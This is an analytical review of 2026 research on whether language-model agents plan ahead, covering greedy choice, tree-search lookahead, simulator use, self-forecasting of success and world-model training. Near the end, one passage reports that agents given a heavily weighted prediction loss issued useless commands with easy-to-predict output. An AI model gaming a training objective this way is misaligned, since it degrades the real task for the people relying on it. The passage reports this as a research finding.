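Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that a language model reasoning step by step chooses greedily. On their account, the model gives every available action a score $\hat u(s,a)$ for how good it looks in the current state, and takes the action with the highest score:

$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \hat u(s,a)$$

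Better reasoning may improve the scores, but Wang and colleagues say it can't change an early choice in light of that choice's consequences, whether the reasoning comes from prompting, a wider search or reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues support the argument with three proofs about deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result. For any score that ranks action $a$ above action $b$ in some state, they build an environment where neither action gives an immediate reward, but $a$ leads to a dead end and $b$ leads to a state where the next step gives a reward $M$. The greedy policy takes $a$ and gets no reward, and its loss can be arbitrarily large because $M$ can be any size.

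The next proof concerns beam search, which keeps the $B$ best partial plans instead of one. The environment has one good action with a score of 0 and $B+1$ decoys with a score of 1. The decoys take all $B$ places at the first step, so the search drops the good action.

The last proof shows that lookahead solves the original problem, because an agent that simulates both actions finds the reward $M$ and takes $b$. Wang and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, but the simulation in the proof covers two transitions, the action and the step after it. Elsewhere they define lookahead of depth $k$ as the sum of the first $k$ rewards. Under that definition, lookahead of depth one would return zero for both actions, and the agent would fall back on the misleading score.

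They also prove that lookahead has a similar weakness of its own. If an episode lasts $H$ steps, the agent looks $k$ steps ahead and no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, then in some environments it misses at least

$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

If each reward lies one step beyond the point where the agent's simulation stops, an agent that looks 2 steps ahead can miss ten maximum-size rewards in a 31-step episode, and one that looks 5 steps ahead can miss five. An agent that simulates deleting the folder and reading the disk report, but not the 2 a.m. billing run, has the same problem.

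### Scores that already include the future

A small example shows what these proofs leave open.

| Action | Reward now | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

An agent that scores actions by their immediate reward takes A. An agent with lookahead simulates both actions, adds up the rewards and takes B. But an agent can also take B without simulating anything, if it scores each action by the total reward that followed it in past episodes. It then compares 0.9 for A with 1.4 for B. This agent is greedy in the sense of the formula, but it isn't short-sighted, because its scores include later rewards.

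Reinforcement learning tends to produce scores of this second kind. Suppose GRPO samples four attempts, two that take A and earn 0.9 each, and two that take B and earn 1.4 each. The mean reward is 1.15 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantage is −1 for each A attempt and +1 for each B attempt. The update makes B more probable, although the model never predicted what B would lead to. If later rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$, B is worth $0.4 + \gamma$, which is still more than A's 0.9 if $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

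The proofs therefore don't show that policies trained by reinforcement learning must be short-sighted. Wang and colleagues state that they don't assume the score reflects future reward, and they fix the score before building the environment where it fails. Training in that environment would change the score. Greedy choice alone also doesn't restrict what a policy can do, because every deterministic policy, even the best possible one, is greedy for some score. One such score gives 1 to the action the policy takes in each state and 0 to the others.

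The proofs show that learned scores can mislead an agent in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the later rewards are swapped after training, so that A leads to 1.0 and B to nothing. The learned scores still favor B, which now earns 0.4 in total. An agent that simulates outcomes with an accurate world model chooses A and earns 1.9.

Switching the rewards would also be a good test for reasoning models. Researchers could leave the actions looking as they did in training, state in the prompt that they now lead to different later results, and see whether the model's choice changes. If it doesn't, the model was probably relying on learned scores.

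Learned scores also include only the rewards that arrived during training. If every episode ended before B's later reward came, GRPO would compare 0.9 with 0.4 and teach the model to take A. Similarly, if the episode for the agent on the server ends as soon as the disk has room, its score leaves out any later rewards.

A reasoning model may not choose by a fixed score. Its chain of thought can consider the results of A, then those of B, before choosing one, which is lookahead written out in words. We can't tell from the formula whether reasoning models actually do this.

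### Trap actions in a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues tested their account on questions that can be answered from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. A graph might link a film to its director and the director to a birthplace. To find out where the film's director was born, an agent starts at the film and follows two links, choosing from the available links at each step.

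The researchers used three datasets. Most WebQSP questions need one or two links, ComplexWebQuestions questions typically need two to four, and GrailQA questions are more varied and complex. The researchers gave the agent a piece of the graph that always contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure.

The agents used the same model and software, except for the method of choosing links. The single-step method took the link with the best score. Beam search kept eight partial paths. Lookahead followed each link two steps into the real graph before choosing.

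The researchers also looked for what they call myopic traps. A trap is a first action that ranks near the top by the local score but makes the answer unreachable, or much farther away than another action would. The table averages the results over the three datasets and includes FLARE, a more elaborate form of lookahead.

| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
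| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The methods did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first action, and all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap. Most of the difference between the methods therefore came from the first choice.

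The trap figures need some care because a trap is defined partly by its high local score. An agent that picks the highest local score will therefore fall into traps more often than one that uses other information. The other two measures also favor lookahead, and they don't have this problem because they depend only on the graph.

A more serious limitation is that these diagnostic tests by default used Llama 3.1 8B, a small, non-reasoning model from 2024. The researchers also imposed the rule of taking the highest-scoring link. The results show that this rule works badly in these graphs, but they give little evidence about whether a model trained by reinforcement learning would follow it.

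### How FLARE works

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation). It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from strong Go and chess programs, to simulate many possible futures from the current state and explore the promising ones more.

A language model first proposes up to eight actions. FLARE then runs 16 simulations, each up to three steps deep. Within a simulation it chooses the action with the highest value of

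$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)+1}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average score of earlier simulations that used the action, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those simulations, $N(s)$ is the number of simulations that passed through the state, and $c$ is 1.4. The second term gives a bonus to actions FLARE has rarely tried.

In the server example, FLARE might run 12 simulations. Nine start by deleting the folder and have an average score of 0.6, and three start by moving it to another disk and have an average score of 0.5. Deleting gets $0.6 + 0.70 = 1.30$ and moving gets $0.5 + 1.10 = 1.60$, so FLARE tries moving the folder next, even though its average is lower so far.

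At the end of a simulation, a language model scores the whole path by comparing it with others. FLARE includes this score in the average of every action on the path, so a bad ending lowers the averages of the actions that led to it. After the last simulation, the agent takes whichever first action has the highest average, observes what really happens and starts the search again. To save computation, FLARE reuses the score of an earlier path when a new one is nearly the same.

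Wang and colleagues tried all four methods with four models in two existing agent frameworks. These are the average scores.

| Dataset | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexWebQuestions | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| WebQSP | 78.2% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.9% |
| GrailQA | 76.5% | 79.0% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B using FLARE scored higher than the much stronger GPT-4o using the single-step method in five of six comparisons, and 0.1 points lower in the other. FLARE's remaining failures came more often from going in circles or stopping too early than from a bad first choice.

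These are large gains for a change in how the agent chooses. But none of the four models, two versions of Llama and two of GPT-4o, was a reasoning model, so the experiment can't show how much FLARE would add to one, which may already compare possible futures in its chain of thought. FLARE also had access to the true links of the graph, so it never had to predict the result of an action. An agent working on a server would have to predict the results itself or try its actions on a copy of the system.

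### Planning in advance and planning on the spot

Wang and colleagues respond to the objection that reinforcement learning can teach a model scores that account for long-term results. They describe reinforcement learning as offline planning. They say training builds long-term results into the model's weights, but the agent does not explicitly simulate alternatives and revise its early choices while acting.

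Their own comparison of agents on 200 household tasks in ALFWorld suggests that planning in advance can work very well. ReAct is a standard format in which a model alternates thoughts and actions, and Reflexion adds written reflection on earlier failures.

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 61.3% |
| Reflexion | 64.2% |
| ReAct with beam search | 66.7% |
| ReAct with ordinary tree search | 73.5% |
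| Policy trained by reinforcement learning, with thinking | 77.4% |
| ReAct with FLARE | 77.8% |

A trained policy that ran no tree search did about as well as the best tree-search agent, with a gap of less than one task out of 200. Wang and colleagues credit this policy with partial lookahead, so it may have simulated some results in its thoughts or relied on learned scores. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the prompted agents used GPT-4o-mini and the trained policy was presumably a different model.

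The claim about revising choices also seems too strong. An agent that acts one turn at a time can change course after every observation, whether or not it simulates anything. A reasoning model can also abandon a plan partway through its chain of thought, before acting. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to try alternatives this way on mathematics problems.

Planning on the spot should help most when training did not prepare the agent for the situation. If an action is irreversible, the agent also has to simulate its consequences before taking it. FLARE plans again after each step, but this doesn't help once the agent has deleted a folder that has no backup.

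### An exact simulator that agents rarely used well

If poor predictions were all that held agents back, an agent with a perfect simulator should do much better. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* with nine vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The models' tasks were to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, find their way around rooms, move objects with a robot arm and play Sokoban.

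On each turn, the agent could either act or simulate up to three actions. For each simulation, the software copied the current environment, carried out the actions in the copy and returned images of the results. The predictions were therefore accurate, and simulating an action did not affect the real task.

The researchers ran every model without the simulator, with the simulator as an option, and with an instruction to simulate before each action. The table gives average success over the four tasks.

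| Model | Episodes with optional use | No simulator | Optional | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 100% | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
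| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Six of the nine models did worse when allowed to use the simulator, and all nine did worse when required to use it. Qian and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is knowing what to simulate, how to interpret the result and when to act on it. In their case analysis, agents often repeated the same steps or kept planning without making progress. They also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess rather than compare several options, so even agents that simulated often were not necessarily doing lookahead.

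GPT-5's rare use of the simulator in Sokoban is hard to defend. It solved 6% of the puzzles without the simulator, so it had good reason to test its pushes before making them. When the simulator was available, GPT-5 used it in only 14% of episodes, though its success rate also rose to 14%. The much smaller network that Bush and colleagues studied had learned to plan its Sokoban moves internally, without a simulator.

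Part of the harm came from simulations using up turns, rather than from bad judgment. Each episode allowed 15 turns, and a simulation counted as one. Under the forced rule, GPT-4o-mini spent on average 12.3 of its 14.4 turns simulating, which left about two turns to act, and less than one in the navigation task. By Qian and colleagues' own figures, GPT-5's average number of turns rose from 7.7 without the simulator to 11.3 with forced use, and GPT-5-mini's rose from 7.2 to 13.3, although they report no meaningful difference between conditions.

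The instructions may also have encouraged the agents to distrust and overrule the simulator. The prompt for the frozen lake described the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", even though it was exact.

### What GPT-5's small gain could mean

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning models in the group, were also the only ones whose average success rose when the simulator was optional. This is a hint that training to reason helps a model use predictions, perhaps because practice at long chains of thought makes it better at fitting a simulated result into a plan.

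The gains are too small to be strong evidence, though. The reported percentages imply 684 episodes per model. With access to the simulator, GPT-5 solved about 64 episodes that it had failed without the simulator, but failed about 58 that it had solved without it. The net gain is about six episodes, and the researchers ran each episode only once.

Answers can also change for reasons other than the simulator's predictions. In a separate part of the study, Qian and colleagues gave the models questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it. On one of these tests, 6.9% of GPT-5's answers still changed from wrong to right when the simulator became available, and 6.5% from right to wrong. These changes must come from the different prompt or from ordinary variation between runs.

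With a clear path to success, GPT-5 improved most on the frozen lake, from 77% to 89%. But the share of its actions that were valid also rose there, from 35% to 52%. The researchers limited each turn to 2,048 tokens of output. If GPT-5's hidden reasoning counted toward this limit, the model may sometimes have run out of tokens before giving an action, and part of the improvement may have come from formatting its answers better.

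Even a large gain would not show that reinforcement learning caused it, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Qwen2.5 in much more than its reasoning training. To isolate the effect of that training, researchers would need to give the simulator to the same model before and after it, with enough turns that simulating doesn't reduce the chance to act. They should also count how often the model simulates at least two different actions from the same state and then takes the better one.

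### Predicting one's own success

Agents also need to foresee whether they will succeed. If a failed attempt would do damage, an agent that expects to fail can decline the task or ask for help. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*) tested both models' forecasts of their own success and the decisions the models based on those forecasts.

They measured the forecasts' overconfidence and discrimination. Overconfidence is the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model that gives 90% to every task it will solve and 80% to every task it will fail has perfect discrimination but may still be badly overconfident.

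In the simplest experiment, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most models' estimates separated the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance. Newer and larger models generally did no better, except in Anthropic's Claude family, where overconfidence fell as the models became more capable.

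A second experiment attached money to the decision. A model received nine job offers in a row, with an imaginary dollar to gain for each success and a dollar to lose for each failure. It gave a forecast for each job, then accepted or declined. If its chance of success is $p$, accepting earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\cdot 1 = 2p - 1$$

so a model that only wants to maximize profit should accept when $p$ is above one half. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. Accepting everything therefore earned nothing on average, and perfect forecasts would have earned 50 cents per offer.

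The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts, but the forecasts were too high, so the models earned less than they could have. GPT-4.1 stayed about as confident after repeated failures and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but by the fifth offer it accepted only about half of the jobs, and its profits rose.

Risk aversion explains how a small change in the forecast can have such a large effect. If a model treats a loss as twice as bad as an equal gain, it should accept only when $p$ is above two thirds. Lowering its forecast from 70% to 65% would then change its answer from yes to no.

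This is some of the clearest evidence that language models can choose actions based on their predictions. In the simulator study, by contrast, models had accurate predictions but used them badly. Predictions were much easier to use with the job offers, because each was a single number about the outcome that mattered and the decision came right after it. An agent with a simulator has to decide what to try, interpret images and remember the results over many turns.

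Asking for a forecast just before the decision may also have made the forecast and decision agree. Nobody usually asks the agent on the server how likely deleting a folder is to cause trouble, and an agent that knows of a risk may take it anyway. The researchers also switched off the reasoning models' reasoning in both experiments. Otherwise, a model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its forecast.

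### Do reasoning models make better forecasts?

Barkan and colleagues allowed reasoning in a third experiment, in which agents tried to fix problems in real software on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Agents could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each one they estimated their chance of eventual success. The researchers tested ten model configurations, four of them with reasoning.

The reasoning models were about as overconfident as the others or more so, and no better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. The researchers had expected them to do better, because reasoning training might encourage realistic confidence and changes of course. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail, which eventually narrowed the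 difference between the two.

This fits outcome-reward RL, which scores an attempt by its result, regardless of how confident the model was that it would succeed. Neither PPO nor GRPO rewards the policy for stating an accurate forecast.

However, the experiment compares different models rather than the same model before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-5.1 was tested with reasoning off and on. Its discrimination improved significantly between the first step and the end of a task with reasoning off, but not with reasoning on. Both configurations use the same trained model, so this difference reflects the effect of reasoning during the task, not of training. The reasoning model o1's discrimination did improve significantly as it worked.

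Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) also found that agents were overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, they asked agents to estimate the chance of success before, during and after a task, and some agents that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted 77%. Estimates made before the work began tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, though the difference was not always significant. Agents gave the most realistic estimates when the prompt told them to look for bugs.

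A forecast of success covers only the consequences that count as success. The agent on the server could correctly say that it is 95% likely to free enough space without foreseeing that the invoices won't go out.

An agent can also score well on discrimination without foresight. Suppose half of its tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. If it always predicts 90% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, it scores 0.90 for discrimination over the whole set. But it scores only 0.5 among attempts at the same task, because it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. An agent could also do well by noticing that long attempts usually fail.

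*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) sets out a way to separate these effects. At each step $t$, the agent states a confidence $c_t$ along with its action, and the target is the chance that the whole episode will succeed, given everything so far:

$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The paper uses eventual success as the target because a long task usually has many valid routes, so there may be no single correct action at a given step. It then separates foresight from the effects of task difficulty and of how far the attempt has gone. In the example above, that means comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task after the same number of steps. An agent that only recognizes hard tasks would do no better than chance at telling them apart.

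## Training models to predict the results of their actions

Outcome-reward RL never compares what an agent expected with what happened. Several groups have added this comparison to training, and their experiments also test what agents learn from task reward. If training an agent to predict results improves it even when it already learns from task reward, then it had probably missed something about the environment when trained on task reward alone. These experiments need good controls, because extra training can also help for reasons unrelated to prediction. For example, the agent might only learn to write valid commands or stop repeating itself.

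### How RWML works

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduced RWML, the prediction training that Xu and colleagues later used in their weight analysis. The researchers first trained a network with RWML, then trained the same network for task success. For ALFWorld, they started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

They first had this model attempt 2,048 household tasks three times each, then split the records into transitions, about 21,000 of which were available for training.

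Next they removed most of the easy transitions. They trained a second model on a tenth of the data and had it predict each remaining reply ten times. If any of the ten predictions was correct, they kept the transition with a probability of 10%. The paper describes easy transitions as ones the second model consistently got right, but the threshold it used was zero successes. The filtering left 15,813 transitions.

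About 43% of the starting model's actions were invalid. Without the filter that removed easy transitions, these actions dominated the training, and the agent's success rate fell to 2.9%, below where it started.

In the main training stage, the model reads the history and the action, reasons in writing, and predicts the reply. An embedding model turns the prediction $\hat o$ and the real reply $o$ into lists of numbers, $E(\hat o)$ and $E(o)$, which point in similar directions if the texts have similar meanings. The distance between them is

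$$d(\hat o, o) = 1 - \frac{E(\hat o)\cdot E(o)}{\lVert E(\hat o)\rVert\,\lVert E(o)\rVert}$$

The prediction gets a reward of 1 if this distance is below 0.2, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the lists had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would be 0.04 apart, close enough for the reward, but (3, 4) and (1, 0) would be 0.4 apart, which is too far. GRPO then compares eight predictions for the same transition and makes the rewarded ones more likely. The researchers also tried using a language model as the grader, but it sometimes gave high scores to predictions that showed no understanding of the game.

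In one example, the agent needed a knife and was considering going to countertop 1. The trained model predicted that the countertop would hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. It held two butter knives, a spoon, two forks, a mug and several other things, but no bowl. The model has learned what countertops usually hold. This is useful in ALFWorld, where much of the work is finding things, but it is different from knowing what an action will change.

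RWML raised the share of predictions that earned the reward from 16.8% to 76.2% on 512 unseen transitions. Human judges, who did not know which model had written each prediction, accepted 11% of those made before training and 67% of those made after.

### What RWML adds to task reward

The researchers also used RWML on $\tau^2$-Bench, the simulated customer-service job, starting from Qwen3-8B. The table gives average success rates.

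| Training | ALFWorld | $\tau^2$-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task reward | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

In ALFWorld, training on task reward alone raised the success rate by 68 points. Training the agent first with RWML, to predict the results of its actions, added another 6.9 points and eliminated more than a third of the remaining failures. On unfamiliar tasks, failures fell by about half, from 20.8% to 9.9%. Some of this improvement may come from longer training, because the combined agent received almost 1,000 more updates than the agent trained only on task reward.

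RWML did relatively better on $\tau^2$-Bench. In the benchmark's official setting, where GPT-4.1 plays the customer and conversations can be longer, task reward alone reached 38.0%, RWML alone 45.3%, and both together 46.0%. One likely reason is that the benchmark has only 178 training tasks. Task reward gives one number per attempt, whereas the same tasks yielded 5,578 transitions for training the model to predict.

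The researchers had to adapt the method for tool replies, which are structured records. Leaving out one field can change a record's meaning while barely changing its embedding, so they scored these predictions by how much their wording overlapped with the real reply. They also replaced database values with descriptions of their type, so the model learned that a customer lookup returns a name and an identification number without memorizing individual customers. When they scored predictions only by embeddings, RWML alone reached 34.7% instead of 38.8%.

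After RWML, the agents also wasted fewer actions. In ALFWorld, invalid or unproductive actions fell from 59.3% to 39.5% of the total, and on $\tau^2$-Bench invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. Predicting the reply to a malformed call requires recognizing that the call is malformed, so better prediction could explain this improvement.

To rule out other explanations for RWML's improvement, the format-only control used the same data and training budget but rewarded any well-formed output. The control produced only small gains, so the RWML paper concludes that the rest of RWML's improvement comes from learning to predict. However, once every output in a group has the right format, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from GRPO. The control model may therefore have stopped learning early, while RWML continued to change its model.

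### Training with wrong answers and coin flips

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) used controls that don't have this problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict ALFWorld replies as in RWML, but with three versions of the reward. The first compared each prediction with the real reply. The second compared it with a reply from a different transition, so the model learned the wrong answers. The third set the reward by coin flip, regardless of the prediction. Coin flips give all eight predictions in a group the same reward less than 1% of the time, so GRPO almost always has differences in reward to learn from.

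The next table gives the results when the agent could see a list of allowed actions.

| What earned the reward | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| The real reply | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| A reply from another transition | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| A coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training with real replies raised single-attempt success by 25.8 points. Training with wrong replies raised it by 23.1 points, even though it made the predictions much worse, and training with coin flips raised it by 18.9. Most of the improvement this training gives an agent on its own therefore doesn't depend on correct information about the environment.

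Almost any of this training reduced some simple problems in the starting model. Before training, the model spent about a quarter of its steps repeating the same cycle of observations and actions, and it failed to execute an action in 63% of its steps. After training, even with wrong replies or coin-flip rewards, these figures fell below 4% and 20%. The trained models also compared alternatives more often before acting. It isn't obvious why random rewards should have these effects, since on average they favor no particular answer.

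When Che and colleagues removed the list of allowed actions, training on real replies gave the worst result of the three, with 9.0% success in one attempt compared with about 14% for each of the others. More accurate predictions evidently didn't help the agent write commands the game would accept.

So the rise from 13.0% to 32.6% in the RWML paper is poor evidence that the starting model lacked foresight. The later rise from 81.0% to 87.9% is better evidence, because training for task success should already have reduced loops and invalid actions. Che and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include this second stage. A direct test would train with coin flips first and task reward afterwards, then measure how much of the 6.9-point gain remained.

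### Predicting replies while learning the task

An agent can also practice prediction during agentic RL, since every attempt already contains the environment's replies. Lu and colleagues call their version of this PaW. It adds a prediction loss to the usual loss on actions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}}$$

PaW first chooses which replies to learn from. It scores each action by averaging $-\log q$ over the action's tokens, where $q$ is the probability the agent gave each token. A two-token action with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.16, and one with 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.80. PaW keeps the three quarters of transitions with the highest scores, because a less certain agent probably has more to learn about what its action does.

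PaW then changes the prediction loss. The usual loss, $-\log p$, pushes hardest on the tokens the model least expected, and many of these are product codes or other details that no one could predict. It uses $1-p$ instead, and ignores tokens that the model already gives a probability above 0.2. The table shows how strongly each loss raises the model's score for the true token.

| Probability of the true token | Push from the usual loss | Push from PaW |
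|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

PaW therefore concentrates on tokens to which the model assigns some probability, but too little. It stops raising a token's probability at 20%, so it isn't designed to make the model a precise predictor.

PaW sets $\lambda$ separately for each group of attempts. It divides the group's average reward by the maximum reward and subtracts the result from 1. If six of eight attempts succeed, $\lambda$ is 0.25. If all eight fail, $\lambda$ is 1, so the model practices prediction most where GRPO can't learn anything from the rewards.

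Lu and colleagues tested PaW in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online store. They combined PaW with GRPO and with GiGPO, a stronger variant that assigns credit to individual steps more precisely.

| Model and method | ALFWorld, without PaW | ALFWorld, with PaW | WebShop, without PaW | WebShop, with PaW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 70.0% | 77.9% | 60.6% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 87.6% | 90.4% | 66.2% | 75.3% |
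| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 77.6% | 80.6% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 90.8% | 91.8% | 73.8% | 76.7% |

In ALFWorld, PaW's gains shrink as the agent without it gets better. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PaW adds 3.0 points to GRPO but only 1.0 to GiGPO. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since PaW removes similar shares of the failures, 13% with GRPO and 11% with GiGPO. The share differs more between model sizes, since PaW removes about a quarter of the smaller model's failures. A stronger model trained with a better RL method seems to benefit less from PaW, at least in a simple household game.

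PaW helped most where training on task reward alone barely worked. Llama 3.2 3B rarely completed a purchase in WebShop, so GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce, and the model reached only 4.0%. With PaW it reached 62.2%. Practicing prediction led the agent to its first successes, which task reward could then reinforce.

Lu and colleagues also tried wrong targets, but their results differ from those of Che and colleagues. In ALFWorld, the small model trained with GRPO scored 70.0% without PaW and 77.9% with it. It scored 72.2% when actions were paired with the wrong replies and 69.8% when the targets were random tokens. Most of PaW's gain therefore depended on correct replies. The two findings are compatible if any training fixes the simple problems, because the task reward in PaW is already fixing them, so wrong targets add little.

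### Terminal agents and what GRPO leaves unlearned

In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) added a prediction loss to the training of agents that work at a command line. This was the usual loss multiplied by 0.05. They also measured, before and after training, how well the models predicted terminal output in sessions recorded from a stronger model.

GRPO alone barely changed these predictions, although it raised Qwen3-8B's success on 100 held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%. With the added loss, success reached 63.7% and the average prediction loss fell from 0.29 to 0.07, so the probability the model typically gave to the true next token rose from about 75% to 93%. On a less familiar set of tasks, the prediction loss fell from 0.46 to 0.32.

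This is a second direct measurement of whether task reward teaches next-state prediction. Xu and colleagues found that task reward made prediction worse in ALFWorld, and Shrivastava and colleagues found almost no change at the terminal. Neither found the improvement we would expect if task reward gave models a general understanding of what their commands do. However, the models in both tests had to predict without reasoning first.

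On TerminalBench-2.0, a much harder public test, ECHO roughly doubled the success rate, from 2.7% to 5.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 5.2% to 10.8% for Qwen3-14B. The number of successes was small, however. The researchers ran each of the 89 tasks five times, and Qwen3-8B went from 12 successes to 23 in 445 attempts. A third model, already trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations, gained only one success.

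### Whether learning to predict gets in the way of the task

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* that an agent should learn how its environment works before it pursues reward. In their method, SPA, the model plays a game and, before each action, writes down the current state, a plan and the state it expects next. The researchers replace both states with the true ones and fine-tune the model on the corrected text. They then train it with PPO, rewarding only task success.

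They compared SPA with VAGEN, an earlier method that gives the agent an extra reward during RL for describing and predicting states accurately. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on three puzzles. In every row except the first, the prompt also describes the state more clearly, for example by giving coordinates.

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 25.6% | 22.1% | 0.0% |
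| Task reward, clearer states | 52.7% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
| VAGEN, as Chen and colleagues rebuilt it | 44.5% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| SPA | 59.8% | 70.9% | 59.6% |

In Sokoban, most of the improvement came from making the board easier to read, and SPA's prediction stage added only another 7.1 points. In FrozenLake, the prediction stage added 43.3 points.

The content of the predictions mattered here too. When the researchers left the model's own mistaken states in the fine-tuning text, success in Sokoban fell to 39.2%, well below its rate without the prediction stage. SPA's agents write their predictions immediately before acting, so learning to predict wrongly could easily lead to bad moves.

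While these agents trained for task success, the accuracy of their written predictions rose from 31.9% to 46.6%. This is some of the best evidence that task reward can improve prediction. It fits Hanna and Corrado's account, because the model was already writing predictions that could help it act. But Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they measured accuracy on the agent's own games, which may have become easier to predict as it learned to play well.

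They tentatively suggest that VAGEN did worse because a reward for prediction interferes with learning the task. This could happen if two attempts both fail, but the agent predicted the board more accurately in one of them. The prediction reward gives that attempt a higher total reward, so the update can make its losing moves more probable along with its good predictions.

The researchers' experiments show that SPA worked better than their version of VAGEN, but don't support this explanation very well. Across four models in Sokoban and FrozenLake, VAGEN beat the same training without the prediction reward in seven of eight comparisons. Sudoku was the only game where it did worse with every model.

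PaW and ECHO also train prediction during RL, and both improve the agent. They avoid the problem with the two failed attempts by using a separate loss for prediction. This loss trains the model to assign higher probability to the tokens of the environment's replies, and accurate predictions don't increase the reward for the agent's actions.

Even a separate prediction loss can interfere with task performance if its weight is too high. Shrivastava and colleagues found that weights between 0.01 and 0.05 worked well, but task performance stalled or fell at 0.1. At 0.2, some agents issued useless commands whose output was easy to predict. An agent could keep its prediction loss low, for example, by repeatedly listing the same empty folder. Lu and colleagues saw a milder effect when they used the usual prediction loss in PaW. The small model's success rate in ALFWorld fell to 68.5%, slightly below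 GRPO alone.

Prediction training therefore does not necessarily have to come first. Xu and colleagues trained prediction both before and during task training, using RWML first and then adding a small prediction loss. Compared with RWML followed by ordinary task training, success rose from 87.0% to 90.4% on similar tasks but fell from 81.8% to 79.5% on unfamiliar ones.

### Two results for the same recipe

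Researchers can also teach prediction by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the exact reply. The RWML paper compared this method with RWML on the same transitions. In ALFWorld, supervised prediction followed by training on task reward reached 80.4%, almost the same as training on task reward alone. Xu and colleagues later repeated the comparison and got 60.8% with supervised prediction first, far below their 78.3% with task reward alone. The two papers share an author, Xiao Yu, and use the same starting model.

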